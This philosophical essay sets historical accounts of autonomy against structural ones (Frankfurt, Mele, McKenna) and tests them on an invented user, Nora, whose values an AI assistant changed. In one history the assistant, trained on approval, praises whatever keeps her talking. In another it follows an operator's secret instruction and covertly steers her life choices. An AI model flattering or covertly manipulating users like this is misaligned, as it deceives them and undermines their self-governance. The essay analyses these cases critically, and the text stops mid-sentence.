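# Historical and structural accounts of autonomy when an AI shapes what people endorse

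## Autonomy, endorsement and the question an AI raises

Autonomy is governing oneself by desires and values that are one's own. The word joins the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and the Greeks used it of cities that made their own laws. It became a common word for a property of persons only in the Enlightenment, chiefly through Immanuel Kant, who used it to mean the power of a rational will to give itself the moral law. Most philosophers now write about the more modest idea of personal autonomy, which can concern any part of a person's life, such as what job she takes, whom she sees and how she spends her evenings. Other people ordinarily leave these choices to her, largely because the values behind them are hers.

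Many people now talk with AI systems, some every day for months, and a person may come away with new values that she approves of. Whether her approval makes those values her own depends on what it takes for any value to be someone's own. Philosophers have argued about this question since the 1970s, mostly with hypnotists and brainwashers in mind.

### What makes a desire one's own

Accounts of autonomy usually have two parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to reason, control oneself and act on one's decisions, unimpeded by disabling illness or systematic self-deception. Authenticity requires that the desires and values a competent person acts on be her own. Neither competence nor the absence of obstacles is enough for autonomy. Christman, in *Constructing the Inner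 Citadel* (1988), imagines someone acting on a preference that a hypnotist has put into her brain. Nothing stops her from doing what she wants, but the preference is not her own.

The bar for both parts is fairly low. Theorists separate basic autonomy, which most adults have unless illness or oppression deprives them of it, from an ideal of complete authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Basic autonomy is the barrier to paternalism, meaning interference with a person for her own good. If every outside influence made a value inauthentic, no one would have even basic autonomy, and the concept wouldn't help us distinguish a good teacher from a brainwasher.

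Authenticity is the harder part to explain, because the self that governs and the self that obeys are the same person. *Personal Autonomy* (Buss and Westlund, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) compares this with the political case of an army dictating to a president which laws to approve, where an observer can see which of the two parties is giving the orders. One person does not contain two such parties, so a philosopher who says that a craving "took over" has to explain in what sense the craving was not simply the person wanting something.

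Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin looked for the answer in what a person thinks of her own desires. A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting to be moved by ambition. The standard example, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative*, is a smoker who enjoys smoking but wishes he did not want to. The craving is part of his psychology, but he does not stand behind it, so when he gives in he acts against his own will. A second smoker has an equally strong craving but is content to be someone who craves cigarettes. On this view, he does what he himself wants when he smokes, even if he could not stop. The two men differ in endorsement, which is a person's approval, on reflection, of one of her desires or values, or of an influence on her.

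The idea also had a practical motive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt and Dworkin wanted to know which decisions deserve protection from paternalism, and thought a decision does when it is rooted in the person's own values and commitments. A friend who hides the first smoker's cigarettes is supporting him in a conflict with himself, while a friend who does this to the second smoker is just bossing him about.

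Christman pointed out that "identification", the older word for endorsement, is ambiguous. It can mean only admitting that a desire is mine, which an addict can do without being any freer of his addiction. It can also mean approving of the desire, but then a person would have to be "perfect (in my own eyes)" before all her desires counted as autonomous. The second worry is fair for traits a person accepts grudgingly or half disowns, but it has less force when she says outright that she is glad to have changed.

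A more serious problem is that a person's approval of their desires also has causes. Christman's survey describes a woman whose upbringing and schooling have led her to see the life of a subservient housewife as her true calling. She wants to serve and approves of that desire, but the same conditioning produced both the desire and the approval, so their agreement is poor evidence that either is her own. In a variation by Marilyn Friedman, another critic whom Christman discusses, the woman hates doing the dishes but does them anyway because of principles that her conditioning gave her. Her dislike of the task is arguably more her own than those principles are.

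### The point where the two views part

Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, built an answer of sorts into his definition, which sets two conditions. The first, authenticity, is that the person identifies with her desires, goals and values. The second, which he called procedural independence, is that nothing has influenced her in ways that "make the process of identification in some way alien to the individual". The contented housewife meets the first condition, but whether she meets the second depends on how her upbringing affected her ability to reflect.

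Procedural independence must allow for some influence from other people. Vice (1999) notes in *Personal Autonomy* that no one acquires all her desires without help from family, church or neighbours, so she reads the condition as ruling out only certain ways of influencing a person's reflection. She adds that even a value once forced on a person can later become her own, provided she has kept the capacity to examine and change it. This seems right, and it matters for historical accounts of autonomy because a bad origin need not compromise a value permanently.

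Dworkin's 1988 list of the influences that the condition rules out, which John Scott quotes in a thesis on informed consent, contains hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence. Dworkin wanted a principle behind the list but admitted that he did not have one. In the *Epilogue* (1988, online 2012) to *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* he called this perhaps the most crucial remaining conceptual problem. He could offer only a rough contrast. We think of someone else as responsible for a person's reasoning and conclusions when she is influenced by hypnosis or deception, but not when she is influenced by true information and rational inquiry. By then he had also loosened the first condition. He required only that a person can ask whether she identifies with her motives and can change them in light of her answer, not that she in fact identifies with them.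 His reason was that this is exactly the capacity a brainwasher attacks. Vice objects that a capacity a person never gets to use gives her no control over her life.

The field divides over whether to keep the second of Dworkin's original conditions. On a structural account, also called internalism, autonomy at a time depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together at that time. Frankfurt held such a view, on which the causes of a person's approval don't matter. On a historical account, also called externalism or historicism, autonomy also depends on how the person came to have her attitudes. Of its two best-known defenders, Alfred Mele focuses on bypassing, which is changing a person's values without going through her capacities to assess and control them, while Christman requires non-alienation, meaning that she would not feel constrained by a trait and want to repudiate it after reflecting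 on how it arose. Anderson's *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) draws much the same line, with Frankfurt and Michael Bratman on the structural side and Dworkin, Christman and Mele on the historical side.

### Responsibility, autonomy and deference

Much of this debate is about moral responsibility, specifically whether anyone may blame or praise a manipulated person for what she does. Contributors often treat the answer as if it also settled whether she is autonomous, and some do so on principle. Buss and Westlund, in *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, hold that the minimal conditions for governing an action are the same conditions a person must meet to be accountable for it.

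Others think this conflates autonomy with responsibility. Oshana, in *The Misguided Marriage of Responsibility and Autonomy* (2002), objects that philosophers confuse acting autonomously in one matter with being an autonomous person. In Oshana's view, acting autonomously is closely connected to responsibility for an act, and philosophers wrongly assume that being an autonomous person is too. Fischer, in *What Moral Responsibility is Not*, grants that both autonomy and responsibility involve identifying with the sources of one's actions, but argues that autonomy requires a more robust identification. Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, finds that writers often assert the importance of autonomy for responsibility "too quickly".

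If Fischer is right, a person can own a motive firmly enough to deserve blame for acting on it, but not enough to count as governing herself. Conversely, Buss and Westlund allow that someone may govern herself while being unable to tell right from wrong, in which case she can do wrong without being to blame. So if a thought experiment persuades a reader to excuse a manipulated killer, or not to excuse him, that is some evidence about whether he is autonomous, but it is not conclusive.

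It settles even less about how other people should treat what a person approves of. Blame concerns a past act, whereas a friend, a doctor or an AI assistant wondering whether to go along with a person's values is deciding what to do next, usually when nobody has done anything wrong. They need to know whether her endorsement has authority, that is, whether it gives others a reason to treat the endorsed value as hers and to act on it. Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, argues that the state has a prima facie duty to help its citizens satisfy their autonomous preferences, because what makes a preference autonomous also makes it worthy of respect. If he is right, and the point holds for individuals as well as states, then a doubt about whether a value is the person's own is also a doubt about the reason for helping her live by it.

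Authority in this sense is easy to confuse with the right not to be overruled. In Christman's example, parents keep pre-empting their adolescent daughter's choices by secretly buying her clothes, and even a car, and then surprising her with them. They wrong her because they treat her as though she could not choose, even though they leave her ability to choose intact. A person surely keeps some such right even when one of her values has a dubious history, so questioning the authority of an endorsement does not entitle anyone to reverse it.

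The other is the authority that a person cannot help granting to herself. Buss and Westlund argue that nobody can form an intention without treating her own judgment as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should take somebody's advice. But a person has this authority simply by being an agent. They compare it to the official status of a political leader who has no real power, and it does not guarantee that the person is in control. For the same reason, other people cannot use it to decide when to defer to her.

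### Nora and her three histories

Nora is an invented example. A year ago she sang in a choir and arranged her week around it. Since then she has spent most evenings talking with an AI assistant. She has given up the choir and now prizes solitary project work. She endorses the change wholeheartedly, in Frankfurt's sense of without reservation or inner conflict. She also endorses the assistant's part in it, and tells her friends that it helped her find out what she cares about. Her endorsement is a cultivated endorsement, meaning one that an AI system helped to produce through repeated interaction with the person who gives it.

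She reasons well, keeps her resolutions and is not ill, so her competence is not in doubt. Her present desires, her approval of them and her opinion of the assistant are the same whichever of three histories led to them. Her memories of particular evenings will differ somewhat, but suppose that none of her present attitudes depends on the difference.

In history A, the assistant answered her questions openly. When she first wondered about leaving the choir, it gave her reasons to leave and reasons to stay, including that she would see less of some friends and might miss singing more than she expected. She thought it over and left.

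In history B, the developer had trained the assistant on user approval, so it gave more of the kinds of replies people liked. It praised whatever kept Nora talking. She talked longest about her projects, so it praised those most. She had less to say about the choir, so it praised that little. Nobody intended this result, and no one at the company had an opinion about Nora's choir or knew she had left it.

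In history C the operator, the company that offers the assistant to the public, did intend it. The operator secretly instructed the assistant to steer Nora towards solitary projects and away from commitments that took up her evenings. The assistant did so a remark or two at a time, and she has never learned of the instruction.

Dworkin's authenticity condition holds in all three histories. Procedural independence separates A from C fairly easily, because A is close to the true information and rational inquiry he describes, while in C someone else can clearly be held responsible for Nora's conclusions. History B is harder to classify. Nobody deceived Nora and she carried out no one's plan, yet the replies she got were not the ones best suited to helping her think. Scott suggests presuming that a person's reflection is independent unless the influence on it appears on a list, which would include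 lying, coercive persuasion and manipulation that the person actively resists. History B would pass that test. History C might also pass if the steering involved no lies, since Nora resisted nothing, but this seems to be more a fault in the list than a reason to excuse the operator.

It is also odd that in B and C Nora approves of the assistant's part in the change without knowing what that part was. Meanwhile, the assistant continues to help her plan her weeks according to what she says she values. Does her endorsement have the same authority in all three histories, for her friends and for the assistant that helped to produce it?

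## The structural view that present endorsement is enough

On a structural account, Nora's new values are hers in all three histories or in none, because her present attitudes are the same in each. She endorses the values wholeheartedly, so on this account they are hers. Defenders of this view have serious reasons for it, although it can sound like a refusal to look at the evidence. Harry Frankfurt, its best-known defender, held it for more than thirty years and, if anything, made it less compromising over time.

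### From second-order volitions to wholeheartedness

In 1971, Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in having second-order volitions. A second-order volition is a higher-order desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act. He called a creature that has none, such as a very young child, a "wanton". Peeters (2016) explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that a wanton may reason perfectly well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act.

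On this account a person has free will when she has the will she wants. Frankfurt's early version still gave a little weight to how she came to have it. He wrote, in a passage quoted in notes from Pomona College, that a person can feel the lack of free will even when her will agrees with her second-order volitions, if she realises that the agreement is "only a happy chance". His willing addict, like the contented smoker, is in roughly this position, since his craving would move him whatever he thought of it. Talbert (2009) explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that Frankfurt thought this addict lacks free will but may still be responsible for taking the drug, because he has made the desire his own by endorsing it.

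The reservation about chance later disappeared. In *I. Taking Ourselves Seriously II. Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) calls the unity that makes a will free "purely structural" and allows that blind chance could produce it. He cannot conceive of any further freedom that a person could lack if she does what she wants, from motives she wants to have, without inner opposition.

He had also come to put less weight on the hierarchy of desires and more on wholeheartedness. In 2002 he wrote that if someone wholeheartedly supports the desire he acts on, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as his moral responsibility goes. He added one requirement, that the desire be fairly well integrated into the person's general psychic condition, because otherwise it isn't really his. A sudden enthusiasm that fits nothing else in someone's life might fail this requirement even if he has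 no reservations about it.

This view distinguishes producing a character from taking responsibility for it. Aristotle thought people are responsible for their characters because their own past choices helped form them. Frankfurt disagrees. He thinks a person takes responsibility for a trait by identifying with it now, whether or not she caused it. Someone who did cause a trait can stop being responsible for its continued presence by renouncing it and struggling against it. This fits many ordinary cases. A woman can make her childhood religion her own although she never chose it, and a man who talked himself into a prejudice at twenty can disown it at forty.

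Frankfurt's lectures also bear on the authority of an endorsement, because they connect endorsement with reasons. Frankfurt argues that merely having a desire gives a person no reason to satisfy it. In his example, a father who has a sudden impulse to shoot his beloved son does not have even a weak reason to fire. The father would have a reason only if he identified with the desire. But love always creates reasons for the person who loves, and it "can have anything as its cause". So if Nora loves her projects, she has reasons to spend her evenings on them, even if a chatbot caused her love. This alone does not give her friends a reason to help her, but they have one if friends should generally help each other do what matters to them.

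Gary Watson, the other leading structuralist, disagreed with Frankfurt about which attitudes make up a person's point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1975 version held that they are her judgments about which actions are most worth performing, rather than her highest-order desires. The two can conflict in someone who wants to be moved by a desire that she thinks worthless, but Nora both wants to be devoted to her projects and judges them worth the devotion.

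### Everyone's character comes from somewhere

Frankfurt applied the view to manipulation without softening it. He had already written that the causes of a person's identifications are irrelevant to whether he acts freely or is responsible. John Martin Fischer objected that brainwashing could then make someone responsible. In his 2002 reply, Frankfurt accepted this. A manipulator might give a person an entire new character, he wrote, and that person would then be responsible for the choices that came from it. Cyr, in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*, collects these passages and tries to work out what argument supports them. Frankfurt's stated reason is that circumstances beyond our control have made all of us what we are. In full, the argument seems to be this:

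1. Circumstances beyond her control have shaped every person's character.
2. People are nevertheless responsible for what they do from their characters.
3. A manipulator does not differ, in any way that matters to responsibility, from the natural forces that shape everyone else.
4. So a person who got her character from a manipulator is responsible for what she does from it.

The first premise is true if it means that no one has controlled everything that shaped them, but false if it means that no one has controlled any of it. Alfred Mele uses this distinction to attack the third premise. His character Chuck deliberately trained himself to be merciless, whereas manipulators implanted a copy of his values in Beth overnight. Circumstances shaped them both, but Chuck also helped shape himself.

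Cyr repairs the argument by considering a person's first responsible action. Anyone who is ever responsible for anything must have had one, perhaps at age four or five. She cannot have been responsible for the character that led to it, since that would require an earlier responsible action. Her character was then entirely a matter of constitutive luck, meaning luck in the character and values one has. If she was still responsible for the action, such luck is not enough to excuse Beth, though Cyr thinks it greatly reduces how responsible she is.

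This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people must always have had some control over where their values came from, but it does not show that all origins are equally good. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, a discussion of Mele's work, recommends a historical condition for developed agents and a nonhistorical theory for toddlers. That division seems reasonable, because a child has to acquire its first values without already having others, while an adult has values and some ability to assess new ones, and a manipulator can override both.

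The argument is also less convincing about authority than about responsibility. A five-year-old may be slightly to blame for pushing her brother, but if she wholeheartedly approves of living on sweets, her parents have little reason to go along with it. A structuralist can fairly answer that she lacks competence, which Nora has. But then we can't learn from the child's case whether a competent adult's endorsement has authority regardless of its origin.

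### The designer and the instant adult

Watson's argument, from 1999, is aimed at compatibilists, who think that people can be free and responsible even if everything they do is causally determined. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Whatever conditions a compatibilist thinks sufficient for free agency, a causally determined world could contain people who meet them.
2. If so, a super-powerful being could create such a world on purpose, by arranging the right earlier conditions under the right laws.
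3. So people could be free and responsible even though a designer had arranged for them to be.

A compatibilist can hardly reject this, and she doesn't need to. Even if she thinks that free people must have formed their values without anyone interfering with their judgment, a designer could set up a world in which a woman meets that historical condition by growing up, arguing with her teachers and settling on her values without interference. Watson's argument therefore doesn't show that free agency "is not an historical notion", though he took the two to go together. Cyr notes that, by Mele's standards, if compatibilism is true, Chuck could be responsible even if a goddess had planned his whole life from the start. Beth still would not be responsible. Mele calls her case a radical reversal, a thought experiment in which someone else suddenly replaces an adult's values.

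Still, if Watson is right, the operator's intention to change Nora in history C cannot by itself make her new values any less hers. Anyone who thinks C is worse for her autonomy than B has to point to something the steering did to her thinking.

Michael McKenna's argument threatens historical views more directly. He imagines a god who creates a healthy thirty-year-old woman, Suzie Instant, in a single moment. The god gives her a lifetime of false memories, and she wrongly believes that she worked for years to acquire her values. Some of these values are "unsheddable", meaning that she could not simply drop them if she tried, but she has good self-control and can act against them. She has to choose, say, between working on an article all weekend and going to her sister's wedding, and she does what her values recommend. In another world, the same god creates Suzie Normal as a zygote and leaves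 her to grow up. At thirty, she happens to be exactly like Suzie Instant, and she makes the same choice.

1. Suzie Normal acts freely and is responsible for her choice.
2. Suzie Instant is exactly like her when she chooses, and it makes no difference that the causes of her character took a moment to operate rather than thirty years.
3. So Suzie Instant also acts freely and is responsible.
4. If she is, it is because of what she is like when she chooses, since she has no past.
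5. Beth, after the manipulation, could be just like her in these respects, so Beth acts freely and is responsible too.

A philosopher who thinks that responsibility requires a suitable past will reject the second step, because Suzie Instant remembers years of effort but never made any. Mele requires only that a person not have a certain kind of bad history. Suzie Instant has no history at all, so he can accept that she is responsible without accepting that Beth is.

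McKenna replies by asking why a bad history should matter. He describes a woman who absorbed the values of her professor parents without ever thinking about them. Overwriting those values would still be objectionable, and the reason can't be that she had worked for them. McKenna suggests the reason is that the manipulator takes away her opportunity to shape her own values. But Suzie Instant never had that opportunity either, so anyone who excuses Beth on this ground should excuse Suzie too.

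That may not be the only explanation. A person can lose values she lived by, whether or not she worked for them, and Suzie had none to lose. A structuralist will say that this loss wronged the old Beth but doesn't settle whether the new values are hers. The dispute then depends on whether Suzie's case or Beth's is the better guide, and intuitions about both are fairly strong. McKenna stayed neutral. He defended the structural view as a live option while admitting that its notion of responsibility struck him as shallower, and he later wrote *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility*.

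### The hard line, and what it costs

Incompatibilists, who think that determinism rules out freedom, use manipulation cases to argue for their view. They claim that a manipulated person is not free and that a person whose actions have ordinary deterministic causes is no different, so the second person is not free either. McKenna distinguishes two replies. The soft-line reply is that the two people differ, and the hard-line reply is that the manipulated person can be free. He recommends the hard line where possible, because an opponent can always rewrite the story to remove the difference.

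The hard line goes against what many people think. Murray and Lombrozo replicated earlier findings that people hold someone less responsible when another person has manipulated him. McKenna offers several explanations. One is that Beth really is responsible for less than someone like Chuck, who is also to blame for making himself cruel. Another is that people may confuse being blameworthy with being someone whom it makes sense to blame. If a guilty woman falls into a coma, there is no point in reproaching her, but she is no less guilty. A structuralist can't use this second explanation for authority, because the question there is simply how others should treat the person, and there is no separate judgment about her to make.

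Talbert offers a positive reason for the hard line. If Beth maliciously injures someone after her manipulation, she shows real ill will, and the victim can reasonably resent it wherever it came from. This is a persuasive account of blame, and it would explain why one of Nora's friends from the choir might be hurt that she stopped calling, even in history C. But resentment responds to an attitude that is really there. Whether the friend should also help Nora stay away from the choir depends on how much weight that attitude deserves, which Talbert's argument does not settle.

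### Can a manipulator implant the approval too?

The oldest objection to Frankfurt is about where higher-order desires get their standing. If a first-order desire needs backing from a second-order one, the second-order desire seems to need backing from a third, and so on without end. Frankfurt said in 1971 that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so she needs no further desire to back it. Watson replied that ending the regress there was arbitrary.

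Peeters traces two later answers from Frankfurt, the first of which compares endorsement with arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person can stop reflecting and decide when she finds no conflict. In 1992 Frankfurt moved from decision to satisfaction, by which he meant the absence of any tendency to change one's condition. Satisfaction isn't another attitude, so it doesn't need a further attitude to support it.

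Peeters grants that this stops the regress but thinks the drawback is too serious, because depression, boredom or laziness may be the only reason a person has no tendency to change. This worry finds some support in Frankfurt's lectures, where he counts "weary resignation" as a way of consenting to one's motives. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic and reads him as trying to avoid passivity in how people care about things. The worry has little bearing on Nora, who is enthusiastic.

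Critics such as Fischer and Mark Ravizza raise a historical form of the regress, which concerns her more and which the contented housewife has already illustrated. As Talbert explains it, the worry is that identification can't make a desire a person's own if someone has implanted the higher-order preferences behind it. Neither decision nor satisfaction helps, because a manipulator could produce both. The arithmetic comparison suggests why this matters. Repeating a sum on a calculator that someone has tampered with will give the same answer, but that agreement is no evidence that the answer is right.

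A structuralist has two replies. The first is that endorsing a desire is what makes it the person's own, so the endorsement can't misdescribe some deeper self. The second is that her opponents face a similar problem. They want to separate reflection that confers autonomy from reflection that someone has corrupted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is very hard to do without relying on the idea of autonomy they set out to explain. The second reply is probably better, because the first amounts to restating the view and won't reassure someone who already doubts that an implanted endorsement can make anything a person's own.

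### Mark and the four thousand donors

Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful" makes the structural view easier to believe. Cyr (2018) uses it in *Carving a Life from Legacy* to defend Frankfurt. The narrator, Mark, has a brain tumour at twelve that keeps him almost constantly happy. The treatment saves his life but damages his brain, and he spends nearly two decades unable to enjoy anything. A doctor then fits him with an artificial neural network she built from the records of four thousand dead men. At first Mark likes everything. He rates any piece of music at least 18 out of 20 and finds everyone he sees beautiful. So the doctor gives him software to adjust his own tastes, and he makes himself crave nothing less healthy than fruit.

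He also decides to fall in love. He turns off his interest in other people for a week, then turns it back on when a woman called Julia walks into the bookshop where he works. He falls in love with her and worries that his love is artificial. When he tells Julia how it happened, she says at first that they chose each other and that things could have gone differently for both of them. The next day she leaves him, because she doesn't want a relationship with four thousand dead men. Later, looking at his father, Mark reflects that his parents and millions of ancestors were already in his head, and that "everyone had to carve a life out of the same legacy."

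Mark meets Frankfurt's conditions when he chooses Julia, and by the end his tastes and his grief seem to be his own. But he agreed to the operation, knows where his tastes came from and holds the controls. Nora, in history C, has none of these advantages. Cyr considers the objection that Mark's knowledge makes the difference, and answers that it would apply too widely. Ordinary people don't know exactly what produced their values either, and we don't conclude that they are unfree.

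This rules out requiring complete knowledge, but not the more modest requirement that nobody hide an important part of the history. Nora may never know why she liked music as a child, and that kind of ignorance is ordinary. But in history C, a written instruction explains much of the change in her, and the operator is keeping it from her. The story therefore supports the claim that a person can own values that others gave her, but gives much weaker support to the claim that how they did it never matters.

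### What the view implies for Nora

If owning a value is enough for an endorsement of it to have authority, then on the structural view Nora's friends and the assistant have as much reason to respect her evenings in C as in A.

A structuralist still need not accept whatever Nora says about herself. She may be ambivalent, unable to decide whether she wants to be someone who misses singing. If she sometimes misses it but treats the feeling as a nuisance and sides firmly with her projects, she is still wholehearted. Her new value might also be poorly integrated. If she still regards friendship as the most important thing in her life, plans holidays around other people and feels uneasy whenever a free weekend arrives, her devotion to solitude would not seem to be part of her character.

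Instability is another warning sign. Frankfurt distinguishes merely wanting something from caring about it. A person who cares about something also wants to go on wanting it, and she will try to revive the desire if it fades. If Nora's enthusiasm fades whenever she spends a week away from the assistant, and she doesn't mind, she never cared about her projects in this sense. Such a week could give her friends evidence of whether she cares, without their asking how the enthusiasm began.

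A structuralist can also consider a person's history, but only as evidence. Values that someone has put into a person abruptly will often fit badly with her other attitudes, so a suspicious origin is a good reason to look harder for conflict. But these checks detect clumsy influence better than skilful influence. The assistant in C worked slowly, which gave Nora plenty of time to adjust her other attitudes. The more skilfully it influenced her, the more clearly her new values pass every structural test.

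The view does allow Nora's friends to be angry on her behalf. McKenna, following Nomy Arpaly, points out that we can recognise a serious wrong against Beth and still hold that she now acts freely and responsibly. Suppose a friend had lied to get Nora to move to another city, and she had come to love it there. Her love of the city would be real, and it would give other people no reason to make her move back, but the lie would still have been wrong. Similarly, the operator in history C wronged Nora by having the assistant secretly steer her. It owes her the truth and perhaps some compensation, even if she would not give up any of her new life. In history B the developer may be guilty only of carelessness, because it did not check how training on approval would affect people like her.

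So a structuralist can condemn what the assistant did in the spring and still think it should help Nora plan her projects in the autumn. By then the values are hers, and the assistant has the same reason to respect them that a friend who had no part in producing them would have.

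## Mele's manipulated agents and the case for looking at history

Alfred Mele has argued since the 1990s that a person's present attitudes are not enough to determine whether her values are her own. He argues mainly by describing pairs of people who are alike now but became so in different ways. If only one of them governs herself, or only one deserves blame, something besides their present attitudes must explain the difference.

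### Ann, Beth and the dean

The story closest to Nora's is in Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy. Beth has thought carefully about her way of life for years and is confident that working such long days would ruin it. Their dean wants her to be more like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to reproduce it in Beth. The psychologists conclude that Ann is productive because of how she ranks her values. The brainwashers give Beth the same ranking and remove every value that competes with it.

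Beth is surprised to find her work so enjoyable and her social life so dull. She supposes that she had grown bored with her old life without noticing, and that she has at last come to appreciate philosophy. When she examines her values, she finds that they fully support her new life, and she embraces it wholeheartedly. Nora gives a similar explanation when she tells her friends that the assistant helped her find out what she cares about.

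Mele's argument from these "psychological twins" runs roughly as follows:

1. After the brainwashing, Beth is just like Ann in every respect that matters to a structural account.
2. Ann's devotion to philosophy is autonomous.
3. Beth's is not.
4. If autonomy depended only on present attitudes, the two women could not differ in this way.
5. So autonomy depends on something else too, and the obvious candidate is how each woman came to have her values.

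A structuralist can deny the third step, as Frankfurt would. Another reply, which Weimer (2009) discusses in *Beyond History*, is to look for a hidden difference between the twins. For example, Beth may be unable to reflect critically on the values the brainwashers gave her. But Weimer points out that a brainwasher need not damage anyone's ability to reflect. He can make the new values so central to his victim's identity that she mostly uses them as standards and seldom evaluates them.

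The last step has a gap, because a person's history is not the only thing outside her present attitudes. Someone might say that a value is autonomous if there are good reasons to hold it, whoever put it there. Mele rejects this view because it departs too far from the root idea of self-rule, and Weimer agrees. This seems right, because the dean would still have chosen Beth's life for her, even if he chose well.

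The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* uses sunburn to illustrate historical properties. Two burns can look and feel the same, but only a burn caused by the sun is a sunburn. Historicists think freedom and responsibility depend on history in this way, while structuralists think they are more like weight, which an object has however it came to have it. The comparison explains the disagreement but doesn't show which side is right.

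If Mele is right, Beth has not herself chosen a life that includes Sundays in the office, so her friends lack one ordinary reason to help her live it. They may well have other reasons, since she would be miserable at the parties she used to enjoy and they have no right to force her to go to one.

### Chuck's values in a gentle woman

Mele's other famous pair of cases concerns moral responsibility. Both sides accept that history can matter to responsibility indirectly. In an example that Cyr repeats in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, Van gets so drunk that he doesn't realise he is impaired, then unknowingly kills a pedestrian while driving home. He is responsible for the death because he was responsible for getting drunk. The two sides disagree about direct responsibility, which is responsibility that doesn't derive wholly from a person's responsibility for something earlier.

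Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals, but he sometimes felt guilty or squeamish and occasionally thought of stopping. He also believed that conventional morality was a system by and for weaklings, and he wanted to be someone who does as he pleases. So he set out to harden himself by being cruel more often, and it worked. He now has no mercy and kills without reservations.

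His counterpart began as a rather unpleasant teenager. She came to see herself as self-centred, petty and somewhat cruel, worked hard to change, and became one of the kindest people on earth. She spends much of her time helping needy people and the local Girl Scouts, and even the thought of killing a fly upsets her. In his 2016 version, Mele calls her Beth, the same name as the philosopher, and she is the Beth in Cyr's and McKenna's arguments. Mele calls her Sally in his 2019 book, *Manipulated Agents*, which helps distinguish her from the philosopher.

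One night, while Sally sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she has always found unpleasant, and the desire surprises her. But when she thinks it over, she finds it fits her values perfectly, and she concludes that she has finally seen the truth about morality. She plans the murder and kills George that afternoon. While she sleeps that night, the psychologists undo their work, and she wakes as sweet as ever.

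Mele wrote Frankfurt's own phrases into the story, so that Sally wholeheartedly stands behind her desire and the desire is well integrated into her psychology. He judges that Chuck is responsible for his murders and that Sally is not responsible for hers. In a companion story, manipulators give Chuck the gentle values that Sally originally had. They do this overnight, and Chuck spends the next day building houses for charity, then drives around buying about fifty boxes of Girl Scout cookies and delivers them to a homeless shelter. His motives are pure, but Mele thinks he deserves no moral credit. This version removes pity as a possible distraction, since a reader might excuse Sally out of pity but few people will pity Chuck for his good day.

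Mele also varies the case to find out which details affect his verdict. Some structuralists require that a responsible person be able to respond to moral reasons, so he describes a Sally who could have shown mercy because of other values the psychologists implanted. He still excuses her. He would judge differently if she could have resisted by drawing on some part of her old character. He also doesn't think it matters whether anyone intended the change. A brain tumour or a strange electromagnetic field in the Bermuda Triangle could do the same to her.

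Some people may not share these intuitions. In *Manipulated Agents*, a review of the 2019 book, Testa reports that Mele and some psychologists presented the stories to adults who were not philosophers, and most agreed with Mele about both Chuck and Sally, so the reaction is not limited to historicists. Testa is less satisfied with Mele's defence of such far-fetched examples, which is partly that his opponents use them too. The complaint has some force, but it is a stronger objection to applying the verdicts to ordinary life than to using them against Frankfurt. Frankfurt made a claim about every possible origin, so one strange counterexample would be enough to refute it.

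### From compulsion to radical reversal

Mele has given more than one account of what sort of history excuses an agent like Sally. He uses "value" in a fairly thin sense, in which a person values something if she is motivated towards it and believes it is good.

His 1995 answer uses a special notion of compulsion, which he marks with an asterisk. As Weimer sets it out, a person is compelled* to have a value if four things are true:

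1. She came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life.
2. Because of the bypassing, she is practically unable to shed it.
3. She did not arrange or carry out the bypassing herself.
4. She has no other attitudes, and never had any, that would support her identifying with the value. (Attitudes do not count here if they are themselves unsheddable products of bypassing that she didn't ask for.)

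If someone is compelled* to have a value, that value is not authentic and she does not possess it autonomously. The capacities in the first clause, which may be fairly modest, include the ability to assess and revise one's values rationally and to identify with values on the basis of informed, critical reflection. Beth had these capacities, but the brainwashers bypassed them.

Unsheddable values, like some of Suzie Instant's, are ones that a person can't simply drop or, Mele adds, even weaken much over the period in question. Calling them "practically" unsheddable covers cases like that of a devoted father who can't uproot his love for his children. He might manage it if the CIA convinced him that his children would flourish if he stopped caring about them and suffer terribly if he didn't. But no such threat is coming and he can't produce one himself, so he is stuck with his love. This alone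 is no reason to doubt that the love is his. In *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, McKenna (2012) suspects that most of the values most people have are unsheddable at any given moment, including his own concern for his wife's welfare. It would therefore be absurd to disqualify every unsheddable value, and Mele disqualifies one only if it also arrived by bypassing.

The third clause protects people who change themselves by unusual means. A man who pays a hypnotist to make him love exercise may end up with a value he never reasoned his way into and can't shake off, but he arranged it. The fourth clause explains why Sally's kindness is surely hers on the morning after the murder, even though psychologists restored it while she slept. She did not ask them to, and she may be quite unable to lose it, but she had earlier built up the attitudes that support it.

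In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele proposed conditions that would be sufficient for responsibility if compatibilism is true. He described a mentally healthy man who has excellent self-control, deliberates reliably, and has beliefs that help him do so. None of the man's relevant attitudes came from compulsion or coercion, a condition that keeps the account historical.

The 2019 condition is narrower again. Mele (2025) quotes it in *Moral Responsibility*. A person does not act freely and is not responsible for an action if:

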